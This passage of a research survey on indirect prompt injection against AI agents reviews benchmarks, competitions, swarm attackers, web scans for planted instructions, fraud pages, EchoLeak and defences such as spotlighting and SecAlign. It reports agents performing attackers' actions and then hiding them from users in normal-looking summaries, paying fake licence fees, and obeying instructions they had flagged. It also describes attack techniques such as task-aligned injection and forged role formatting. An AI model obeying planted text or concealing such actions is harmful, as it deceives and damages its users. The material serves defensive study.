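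They also ran a competition for human attackers, with over 500 participants. People and the search both attacked 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%, but this compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

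### Attacks that fit the user's task

Many successful attacks presented the attacker's action as a step in the user's task, a technique called task-aligned injection. For example, an email might say that the agent must register an invoice with an outside address before it can read the total. Repeating the user's request does little against such an email, because the agent is already working on that request but following a false account of how to fulfil it.

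The WASP experiments give a rough idea of how much it helps the attacker to name the user's task in the planted text. Claude Sonnet 3.7 started on the attacker's task in 50.0% of cases when the text named the user's task, compared with 32.1% when it referred only to "your task". For GPT-4o, the figures were 22.6% and 7.1%. Both agents' prompts included a warning about injected instructions. The gap resembles the earlier results on corrupted plans, where an instruction to leak an address worked only when it was related to the user's request.

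*MUZZLE* (2026) automates this kind of tailoring for web agents. It looks for attack paths that run across several pages and applications, picks places on those pages where an attacker could write, and rewrites the planted text according to how the agent behaves. *Conartist* (2026), which adapts MUZZLE for comparison with a newer method, describes the procedure in more detail. MUZZLE first runs the agent on the user's task without an attack and records what the agent looks at. It then ranks the possible injection points, prioritizing those the agent came across during that run. An attacker model then revises the text using the agent's responses and a judge's feedback.

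An attack fails if the agent never opens the page that contains it. MUZZLE tests this part of the problem, which AgentDojo skips. But the person running MUZZLE can first watch the agent perform the user's exact task, whereas an outside attacker would have to guess the task and rehearse it on a similar agent.

### The Gray Swan competition

The security company Gray Swan AI held a larger public competition in late 2025, with support from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and the UK AI Security Institute. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen.

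An attack also had to stay hidden from the user. In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing email tells the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read. The attack succeeds only if the agent does this and then gives the user a normal-looking summary that leaves out the deadline. A program checked the action, and in all but seven of the 41 scenarios a language model also checked that the final answer revealed nothing.

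Success per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about 53% of those, which gives the 8.5%. Opus 4.5 hid only about 24% of its harmful actions, so its low score is partly due to answers that revealed the attack. A user who reads such an answer may be able to undo a changed setting, but not recall a file the agent has already sent.

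Another reason the published rates may be slightly too low is that they count unsubmitted attempts as failures. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted only a quarter of their attempts.

Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had originally succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker would therefore benefit from developing attacks on the most resistant model he can access. One template, which told the agent it was in a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

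Participants could read the whole conversation up to the injection point and knew which tool call they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues describe their attack success rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. That seems too strong, since a more skilled group or a better automated attacker could exceed them. Most of the models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Reasoning may have helped Kimi K2, since 30% of the rerun attacks succeeded with reasoning on and 35% with it off.

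### INFUSE and agents that use a command shell

The simulated tools in AgentDojo limit what an agent can do. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead gives agents a command shell inside an isolated container, where they can edit files, install software and contact other computers. The benchmark has 40 tasks, such as fixing a program or deploying a service, and 56 attacks, such as stealing login keys or adding an administrator account. The planted text may appear in file names, file contents, settings, terminal output or archives.

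The researchers ran 19 models through 26,220 attacks without any defence. A language model judged that the attack had influenced the agent's actions in 19.6% of runs on average, and automatic checks found concrete damage in 15.4%. By the first measure, rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. Compared with human reviewers, the judging model tended to miss some compromised runs.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest figure, but this doesn't show that the model is secure, because a spending limit cut many of its runs short and the automatic checks found damage in 11.4% of them. GPT-5 had a rate of 26.3% and still completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs. It often treated the planted instruction as a necessary part of the task, so a user who checked only whether the task was finished would rarely have noticed the attack.

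INFUSE's attacks are fixed texts, yet they succeeded far more often than AgentDojo's standard attack now does on leading models. This is partly because many of the 19 models are old or small, but the attacks also compromised GPT-5.4 in 12.6% of runs. Models can score near the maximum on a familiar test and still be vulnerable to different texts in a different setting.

Nguyen and colleagues tested defences with five models on tasks and attacks that they had chosen because agents were especially vulnerable to them.

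| Defence | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Instruction in the prompt to ignore embedded commands | 14.3% |
| Labels marking the source of each piece of text | 25.7% |
| Paraphrasing retrieved text | 41.9% |
| Screening with Qwen Guard | 43.8% |
| Screening with Llama Guard | 44.0% |

The two screening models were built to judge conversations with chatbots, and many of the planted texts look like ordinary technical notes. Paraphrasing made two of the five models more vulnerable. The prompt instruction helped most, but its effect on ordinary work varied widely between models. Under attack, it raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's task completion rate by 42 percentage points and lowered Gemma 3 12B's by 17.

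Reflection AI saw a similarly large effect from a short policy in the developer's prompt, which cut the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attack on Inkling 1T from 43.4% to 1.1%. Neither team let an attacker revise the injected text after seeing the new instruction. When Nasr and colleagues allowed such revisions against spotlighting, another prompt-based defense, it gave Gemini 2.5 Pro almost no protection.

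The software around the model also affects whether an attack succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had compromised their simple shell agent and replayed them in the commercial coding tools Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 22.4% succeeded again. Some of the others would probably have failed on a second run even in the original agent, because models behave somewhat differently from run to run and the researchers replayed only attacks that had already worked.

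### Google DeepMind's swarm of attacking agents

By autumn 2026, even attacks from human competitions rarely worked on some models. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite the company's October safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, in which less than 1% of attacks carried over from the Gray Swan competition succeeded against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. People had originally adapted these attacks to other models, so reusing them turns the competition into another fixed test, though a harder one than AgentDojo.

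The researchers therefore built a stronger attacker of sixteen AI agents in eight teams, each team starting with a different strategy. Each agent writes planted texts, tries them on the target and sees how close they came to succeeding. Agents can read a ranking of the best texts so far and leave notes for one another. Together, they can query the target up to 320 times per scenario.

In each of the 100 scenarios, the attacker has an unusual goal, which is to cause a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task. In one, the user books a tutoring session and the attacker wants the agent to record a particular blood pressure and heart rate. The attack succeeds only if the tool's name and numerical values match exactly and any text matches almost exactly. A model that would otherwise follow an attacker's instructions might refuse to steal a password because it recognises theft. Harmless goals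 remove that reason to refuse, so the scenarios test only whether the model ignores instructions from the wrong source.

The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt, with Gemini 4 Argon also playing the attackers.

| Target | Resisted 150 queries | Resisted the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
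| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The last three models are open-weight, so anyone can download them. They are also the three on which the fixed attack almost never worked in Reflection AI's tests.

Attacks succeeded much more often when the attacker was a stronger model. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack within 150 queries when weaker Gemini models were the attackers. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 76% of scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash but in only 34% against Argon. A model that looks secure today may therefore become less secure, without changing, as attackers gain access to better models.

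The harmless goals make it hard to say how often the swarm would cause real damage. With GLM-5.3 as the attacker, it succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in about 89% of the harmless scenarios within 150 queries. With the same attacker and target, it succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, or 7.5%. But the AgentDojo test also allowed only 25 queries and left Google's usual protective filters on. The researchers did not test the changes in scenarios, query limit and filters separately, so the lower figure could come from any of them.

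### What a rate of 0.5% means

In the Gray Swan competition, Claude Opus 4.5 fell for 0.5% of attempts. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model withstands 99.5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 150 attempts has a probability of 1 − 0.995^150, or about 53%, of succeeding at least once.

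Real attempts violate both assumptions. Suppose a test has 100 scenarios. In five of them, each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and in the other 95 no attempt ever works. The average success rate is still 0.5% per attempt. But after 150 attempts on each scenario, the attacker has almost certainly broken only the five weak ones, or 5% of scenarios, instead of the 53% expected if every attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success.

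The competition results show this effect. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario. The formula predicts at least one successful attack in about 80% of the scenarios, or 30 of them. Attacks succeeded in 13, or 35%. Participants did not spread their attempts evenly, so the comparison is rough, but the successes were clearly concentrated in some scenarios. Attempts that reuse the same template also tend to succeed or fail together.

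Later queries can be more effective because attackers learn from earlier ones. In the swarm experiment, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 queries in 87% of scenarios. If the remaining 170 queries had been no more effective, it would have resisted all 320 in about 74% of scenarios (0.87^(320/150)), but it did so in only 66%. Some of this difference may be chance, but we would expect such a difference if the attackers improved as they went.

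Nobody can convert a success rate per attempt into a rate per scenario without knowing how the successful attacks were distributed across the scenarios. The same results can look reassuring or alarming depending on which rate a developer reports.

| Test and target | What the rate counts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan competition, Claude Opus 4.5 | Attempts | 0.5% |
| Gray Swan competition, Claude Opus 4.5 | Scenarios broken at least once | 35% |
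| Swarm, Gemini 4 Argon, 150 queries | Scenarios broken at least once | 13% |
| Swarm, Gemini 4 Argon, full budget | Scenarios broken at least once | 34% |
| INFUSE, average of 19 models | Runs with a fixed attack | 19.6% |

The similar rates of 34% and 35% don't show that Opus 4.5 and Argon are equally secure, because the attackers, goals and success checks all differed. Reflection AI reports success rates per attempt and per scenario for its own model, Beam. Gray Swan tested Beam with an automated attacker that made up to 200 attempts per scenario. Individual injection attempts rarely worked, but by repeatedly trying, the attacker could find a successful attack in most scenarios.

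The more useful rate for an operator depends on the threat. The rate per attempt is the better guide if a stranger posts one untested text on a public page. If the attacker can test texts on his own copy of the agent and then send one that worked, the rate per scenario is more relevant. Anyone can run such tests on an open-weight model with little risk of being noticed.

### What the tests assume

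In AgentDojo, the Gray Swan competition and the swarm experiment, the attacker's text is already in a result that the agent reads. Anyone estimating harm in deployment therefore has to multiply the attack success rates by the chance that the agent retrieves the attacker's text.

The attacker in these tests also often knows the task. WASP's standard attack names it, and the Gray Swan participants could read the conversation. The swarm could also make hundreds of attempts on one unchanged scenario. By contrast, an attacker who writes a public page may never learn which agents read it or what they did next.

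The success checks also miss some attacks because they test for an action that the user did not want, such as messaging a stranger or deleting a project. If the dishonest seller's false durability claim led the office manager's agent to order his printer, these benchmarks would record a completed user task and no attack.

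## Observations of the open web and of deployed products

Benchmarks measure what agents do when a tester gives them an attacker's text, but they cannot measure how many such texts people have published or why. In 2026, several teams searched the public web for planted instructions, and a handful of cases involved commercial products.

### A search of 1.2 billion pages

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) report one of these searches in detail in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They worked mainly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and processed about half of its October 2025 edition, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as ways of telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions.

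Tutorials and news stories about prompt injection contain the same phrases as actual injections, so two reviewers sorted the matches. They kept a match only if the text served as an instruction to an automated reader, though they accepted matches in HTTP headers without review. Of 27,860 matches in Common Crawl, they confirmed 12,075, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. Another 3,312 came from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, for a total of 15,387.

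Only the Common Crawl figures indicate how common the practice is, because the researchers queried the other two services for pages containing the phrases. In Common Crawl, about 8 pages in every million contained a planted instruction.

Most of the texts are copies or near-copies. After the researchers evened out small differences in wording, 363 templates remained, and 54 of them covered 95% of all instances. The most common one, which tells the reader to return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times. Another, which asks for the same string to be repeated endlessly, appeared on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts. The number of people who have designed an attack is therefore probably much smaller than the number of instances or hosts.

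### Site owners and their reasons

Website operators wrote most of these instructions. In the Common Crawl data, 80.6% of instances were in the operator's own content, 17.6% were in material that a platform hosts for others, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in comments and other contributions from visitors.

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instances by apparent purpose. Some had more than one, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

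| Apparent purpose | Instances | Share | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 58% | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 27% | 1,795 |
| Identify AI visitors | 3,096 | 20% | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% | 121 |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 | 10% | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

The study counts disruption as offensive, which is doubtful for many of these cases. A writer who tells AI scrapers to return random numbers may only want to keep her work out of a training set, and one published example combines the two aims in one notice. Instructions that identify AI visitors are also mostly defensive. For example, an employer might ask any AI that fills in a job application to include a certain phrase, to spot automated applicants.

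A site owner's motive for planting instructions matters less to the agent's user. If an office manager's agent visits a shop's website to find a price and returns random numbers, a stranger has changed what the agent was doing, whether he meant to protect his site or to sabotage her work. A site owner may refuse to serve an agent, but that doesn't entitle him to give it new instructions.

Attempts to profit from agents were less common and highly concentrated. Of the promotional instances, 542 contained demands that AI systems cite a particular page as an authority, all from two hosts. There were 48 attempts to promote a job candidate, spread over 23 hosts. In the disruptive group, 157 instances contained commands meant to delete files or database tables or do similar damage.

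### Text that people never see

About 70% of the instructions were in parts of a page that browsers never display. HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends before the page, held 7,887 of them, mostly under the invented header name "X-AI". Others were in code comments or in structured data, which describes a page to search engines in a fixed format.

The remaining 30% were in ordinary page elements. When the researchers opened those pages in a browser in January 2026, they found 236 instructions visible to a person and 2,703 hidden ones. Much of the hiding used old search-spam methods, such as matching the text colour to the background.

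Another 1,583 had disappeared in the three months since the crawl, often because a job listing had closed or the owner had changed the page. But of the pages with an Internet Archive copy from a year before the crawl, 66% already contained an instruction then. That figure may overstate how long planted instructions last, because the sample included only pages that still had one in October 2025. It would rarely include a page that a fraudster put up for a week and then removed.

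### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues then drew 100 distinct instructions from their collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four formats, which made 5,200 trials.

| What the model received | Followed the planted instruction | Ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
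| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The 8% peak in the paper's summary is the rate for the three smallest models on plain text. The other groups of models followed 2.4% to 3.4% of the instructions in that format. The average for all 13 models, 3.9%, is therefore the fair figure to compare with the 0.2% to 1.1% for structured formats. Across all formats, models followed the instructions in 81 trials, or 1.6%.

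An informal test shows why plain text might be riskier. For *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) published a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI assistants, most of them invisible to people. Text extractors ignore a page's styling, so four of the instructions came through as ordinary sentences that looked no different from the text about collection days. The extractor dropped the other two, which were in a code comment and an image description.

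Many of the failures on the longer formats occurred because the page did not fit into the model's context, so the model returned nothing and could not obey the instruction. These failures do not explain the whole difference between formats. Leaving out the failed trials raises the rate for HTML only to about 1.4%, and the snapshots had few failures to begin with. The formats also differ in what they contain. A snapshot may omit some hidden text, and plain text omits headers and comments, so in some trials the model may never have received the instruction. The rates could therefore understate how often models obey an instruction that reaches them.

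Recognising a planted instruction did not always stop a model from following it. In six trials, the model warned about the planted text and obeyed it anyway. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) describes asking the assistants Claude and Codex to solve a five-question algebra quiz whose PDF contained a sixth, invisible question. Both noticed that the document was odd but still solved all six.

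These trials used fixed texts not adapted to the model or the task, and adaptive attacks succeed far more often. The models also had no tools, so the trials cannot show whether an agent would have gone on to do anything harmful.

The two halves of the study together give a rough estimate of the background risk. An agent that read 100 randomly chosen pages per task would meet a planted instruction in about 0.08% of tasks. If it obeyed 3.9% of those instructions, as the models did on plain text, about 3 tasks in 100,000 would go wrong, usually by producing nonsense. However, agents do not read pages at random, and an attacker who wants money will target the searches that agents make.

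### Scans by Google and Signals Corps

In April 2026, Google published *AI threats in the wild*, a search of Common Crawl. It used software to find typical phrases, its Gemini model to assess whether each one fitted the rest of the page, and people to check the results. The team found pranks, attempts to win recommendations, and requests that AI systems stay away or add useful context to a summary. One page was written to lure agents to a second page that never finished loading.

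A few instructions were meant to steal data or delete files. Google considered these crude and found no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025. Most seemed to come from individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks.

Google also repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This is hard to interpret without the underlying counts, because a 32% rise could mean going from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The growth might also come from one person copying a template to more pages.

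Researchers disagree somewhat about how organised the people planting these prompts are. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint thought that templates shared across domains pointed to organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found the same kind of sharing but did not regard it as proof of coordination. Their reading seems safer, because people also copy jokes and protest notices from one another.

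*Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) reports a scan by Signals Corps, a company that sells security software for agents. The scan covered the headers of 217 million responses from the September 2026 crawl. Nearly 8,000 sites sent a header intended for AI systems, but only 30 sites sent anything that amounted to an injection attempt, and 22 of those were pranks.

The company also tested whether such headers would influence three Claude models in the coding tool Claude Code. The models found the test headers during everyday tasks and did not act on them by default. When the user's request told them to follow the site's directions, they obeyed in 7 of 9 runs. Nine runs are very few, but they suggest that a careless request can lead a model to follow website instructions it would otherwise not act on.

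Another 139 sites sent a header recording whether the server had classified the visitor as an AI bot. Such classification is the first step in cloaking, but Andrews does not report that any of these sites used it to show agents different content.

Most of the headers intended for AI systems pointed to another resource, usually an llms.txt file, in which a site describes itself to language models. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* examined 584,107 such files and found prompt injections in only a few. A file without an injection can still be dangerous. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found files on 120 domains referring to resources that nobody had claimed, so a criminal could claim one and put malware there. Agents had installed such code inside corporate networks.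 The site owners had made an honest mistake, which a search for injection phrases would not have found.

### Fraudulent pages that ask agents to pay

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, describes two groups of web pages that tried to make money from agents. The first posed as documentation for a Python library. The page was filled with keywords so that it would rank in searches for help with the library. Its off-screen text and structured data contained the claim that buying a $3 developer licence would fix an error. The page also gave the option of paying in cryptocurrency and then displayed a fake licence key.

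This attack is task-aligned because it presents the payment as a step towards fixing the user's code. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the low price might be deliberate, since a few dollars would not trigger a fraud alert and would fall within an agent's usual spending limit.

Zscaler built an agent with a browser and payment tools, set no spending limit, and ran it on the page in a sandbox. The agent paid with 4 of the 26 models tested: two older Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. This shows that the page could get a payment from an agent with permission to pay, but not that it ever had outside the sandbox. The cryptocurrency account named on the page had received payments, but they were larger than the page requested, so they may have come from earlier frauds. Even a payment of the requested amount would not have shown that an agent was the victim, because people who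 opened the page saw the same payment options.

The second page imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text told AI systems that the fake address was the official one and should rank first for searches such as those for the service's login page. When the researchers also supplied the real site, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared with other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. An attacker therefore has a better chance if they can keep the real page out of the results, much as planted documents in the retrieval experiments benefited from crowding out legitimate ones.

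### EchoLeak and other attacks on deployed products

In 2025, the company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions by searching their email and documents. The researchers showed that an outsider could send an employee an email that Copilot would later retrieve while answering an ordinary question. Instructions in the email led Copilot to put confidential data in the address of an image. The employee's software then requested the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker.

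The employee did not have to click on anything or even open the email. The attack worked because the model followed retrieved text and the software loaded images automatically, and it passed through retrieval, adoption and action in a real product. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected, so there is no documented harm, but the case shows that serious harm was possible.

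Attackers have also targeted the AI systems used to detect them. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes programs found on the company's hosting service in March 2026 that contained text meant to mislead its automated detection. Such an attacker doesn't have to work to get the text retrieved, because the detection system reads every program it checks.

### Apollo-9 and the pressure on Reddit

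None of the scans looked for false claims, but a televised consumer-protection investigation tested them on live chatbots in March 2026. As Bi and colleagues recount, the investigators invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fabricated expert reviews, rankings and customer testimonials across the web. Several chatbots then listed it among their top choices when asked to recommend a health bracelet.

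The investigation exploited the chatbots' reliance on claims that web pages appear to agree on. It demonstrates more than the sandbox experiments can, because commercial products had to retrieve the false pages on their own. However, it is a single case made for television, and a programme is unlikely to broadcast a failed attempt. Apollo-9 did not exist, so the case documents no loss to buyers.

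Companies with real products have tried much the same through Reddit. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reports that the moderators of r/Biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. The moderators said that sellers were posting covertly so that chatbots would pick up the text, but they also blamed a surge of interest in peptides and a flood of AI-written posts.

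The documented harm in this case was to the forum, whose members could no longer start discussions about two popular subjects. The moderators could see suspicious posts but had no way to tell whether those posts had changed a chatbot's answers, or whether anyone had bought a drug as a result.

*Reddit GEO in 2026* (Tousseyn, 2026) gives better evidence that fake Reddit posts reach AI systems. OtterlyAI, which sells tools for tracking visibility in AI search, created four Reddit communities and faked the activity in them. Their 240 posts brought 474 citations by AI systems. Reddit later deleted all four communities for content manipulation. The account comes from the company itself, and a citation does not mean that the AI system repeated a falsehood. Still, it shows that AI systems can cite manipulated content in their answers before moderators remove it.

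Reddit now treats spam intended for chatbots as a distinct kind of spam, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026). MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reports that Reddit's AI tools have cut users' exposure to spam by 20% and remove nearly 2 million fake votes a day. Those figures cover spam in general, so they do not show how much of it was intended for chatbots.

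### What the scans miss and who reports them

A search for injection phrases finds planted instructions only when they use familiar wording. It would have missed every fake review of Apollo-9 and would miss a buying guide that invents "humidity tolerance" as a criterion for judging printers. The low counts are therefore almost no evidence of how common planted claims and criteria are. Khodayari and colleagues call their result a lower bound even for instructions, because they searched text for known English phrases and could not detect unusual wording or instructions inside images.

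Common Crawl also skips sites that require a login or block crawlers, which excludes most social media, and Google has left that material for a separate study. No web crawl contains private email, the route EchoLeak used. A site could also show planted text only to agents and send the crawler a page without it.

Successful attacks may go unreported simply because nobody notices them. A developer whose agent fixes the bug after spending $3 has little reason to investigate, and a buyer who receives a mediocre printer probably won't suspect an attack. Companies that discover a leak may prefer not to disclose it. The lack of documented losses is some evidence that large, obvious thefts of this kind are still uncommon, but much weaker evidence that small frauds and biased recommendations are.

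Published accounts can also overstate the threat. Security companies sell protection against the threats they describe, and Zscaler's post presents its sandbox results as "measurable real-world impact" before listing the product that detects the pages. The machine-written summary in OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) goes further, stating that the campaigns caused financial losses, which Zscaler had not shown. Similarly, AI News (2026) wrote that web pages were "actively hijacking" companies' agents, although Google had reported attempts but no victims.

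A finding can be correct even when its source has a commercial interest. The Signals Corps scan is more credible because its main result, that most of the injections were pranks, does little to sell the company's software. Google has mixed interests because it sells security services but also wants people to trust Gemini. Khodayari and colleagues had no product to promote, and they released the planted texts and their labels, so other researchers can check the classifications.

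## Tests of provenance labels that the model reads

Attackers gain from mixing their text with text the agent has good reason to trust, so an obvious remedy is to label each piece of text with its origin, or provenance, for the model to read. Provenance labels can record who published a text and whether the agent may follow instructions in it, but a label can correctly name the publisher without specifying the latter.

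### What a valid signature proves

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains a standard for signed records called content credentials. Software that supports the standard attaches a record to a photograph, video or document. The record gives details such as the program that made the file and any later edits. It also includes a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, and the publisher signs the record with a secret key. Recipients can check that the file still produces the same hash and that the signature matches the publisher's certificate.

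If both checks pass, the file has not changed since the publisher signed it. But both can pass whatever the file contains. If the dishonest printer seller signs his product page, the signature is valid because he did publish the page, even if it contains a false durability result or an instruction to AI assistants to buy his printer.

An honest publisher's signature also does not establish that the publisher may give the agent orders. If the office manager's regular toner supplier sends a properly signed invoice, the agent should take the amount owed from it, but the supplier has no right to make the agent forward the manager's other emails. The supplier's authority depends on what the manager has delegated, which the signature cannot show. Signatures help mainly against impersonation, such as the fake DeBank site, and only if the agent knows which signer to expect.

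Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to make a model treat retrieved text as information and not as orders.

### Delimiters and marks

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested three ways of marking untrusted text. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the text. Datamarking puts a special character between the words, and encoding converts the text into a code that capable models can read, such as base64. In each case, the prompt describes the marking and includes an instruction not to obey anything inside the marked text.

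The researchers wrote 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised them without a defence, the attack worked on 50% to 60% of the documents. Delimiters roughly halved the rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. Encoding made GPT-3.5-Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks because the model often decoded the text wrongly, but it mostly did not harm GPT-4's performance.

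Hines and colleagues advised against delimiters because an attacker who learns the closing symbol can put it in his own text. For datamarking, they suggested using a new random mark each time. If the mark has k characters drawn from a set of N, an attacker guesses it with probability 1/N^k, or 1 in 3.2 million for five characters from a set of 20.

Later attackers did not need to guess the mark, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro beat spotlighting almost every time. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also casts doubt on whether marking works mainly by showing the model where text came from. Google's researchers inserted marks into emails every eight characters and found that this helped mainly by breaking up the phrases that trigger an attack.

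Russinovich (2026) retested spotlighting in *CounterSteer* while evaluating his own defence. On 180 AgentDojo scenarios, spotlighting lowered the attack success rate from 48.3% to 42.0% with the open model gpt-oss-20b, but raised it from 10.0% to 12.8% with Llama-3.1-8B. He used delimiters, the version that Hines and colleagues had advised against, so these results provide little evidence about datamarking or encoding.

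### Training models to rank sources

A prompt that tells a model to distrust some text is itself only text. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) instead trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank its sources: the developer's system message first, then the user's messages, the model's own output, and finally tool results. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction unless it conflicts with a higher-ranked one. For example, a car sales assistant should speak Spanish if the user asks.

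The researchers taught the model to follow compatible instructions by splitting a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into pieces, giving the pieces different ranks, and training the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. When instructions conflicted, they mostly trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. A second model, rewarded for confusing the first, supplied examples by writing instructions into search results.

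Robustness improved by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on attacks that the researchers left out of the training, including instructions planted in the results of tools other than the browser. Training worked much better than describing the same ranking in the prompt. However, the trained model more often refused harmless requests that resembled attacks, and Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to still work.

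They also assumed, for simplicity, that every instruction in a web page or tool result conflicts with the user's wishes. This rule is clear about who may give orders but too strict for some work. For example, a user who asks an agent to install a program wants it to follow the installation steps on the program's website.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and penalises some violations more heavily than others. But a finer ranking still depends on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training a model to respect a privileged tag also gives more influence to any attacker's text that gets that tag. The ChatInject attack forges the formatting that separates roles so that a tool result appears to come from a more privileged source.

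### Separate channels for orders and data

Hines and colleagues compare prompt injection to a weakness of old telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as callers' voices. People learned to imitate the tones to make free calls, and a later signalling system moved the control signals to a separate channel. Current language models have no separate channel, but their software can imitate one.

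StruQ, which Sizhe Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, puts the user's instruction and the retrieved data in two fields separated by reserved markers, and deletes any copies of those markers from the data. StruQ also trains the model to ignore every instruction in the data field, even those that don't conflict with the user's.

*SecAlign* (2024) pursues the same aim by training the model to prefer one answer over another. *Meta-SecAlign* sets out a later version of the recipe. Suppose one training example asks for a summary of a printer review, and another asks for a translation of a menu. The software inserts the menu request at a random position in the review, which gives a poisoned input x. The original model also answers each request separately. Its summary becomes the preferred answer y₁ and its translation the rejected answer y₂. Training then minimises:

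loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x))])

Here π is the probability the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability the original model gives to it. The constant β controls how strongly the preference counts, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the summary becomes more likely and the translation less likely, compared with the original model. Because both answers come from the model itself, it learns little from the training besides which request to answer. The finished model takes no more compute to run than the original.

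Russinovich trained gpt-oss-20b with SecAlign and got his best results against fixed attacks. None of the 161 attacks in two of his own test sets succeeded, compared with 70% and 65% without a defence. In 180 AgentDojo scenarios, 9 attacks succeeded instead of 62.

The results against adaptive attacks were mixed. A search through 24 wordings per case succeeded in only 1 of 18 cases, but SecAlign's training had included similar wordings. A stronger attacker, which rewrote its text in response to the agent's behaviour, still succeeded in 47% of attempts in AgentDojo's banking tests. The successful text there was a false claim planted as a line on a bill.

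### Self-play training

A model trained on a fixed set of attacks may learn to resist only those. OpenAI therefore used self-play, training an attacking model alongside the models it attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Wallace also led the instruction hierarchy work.

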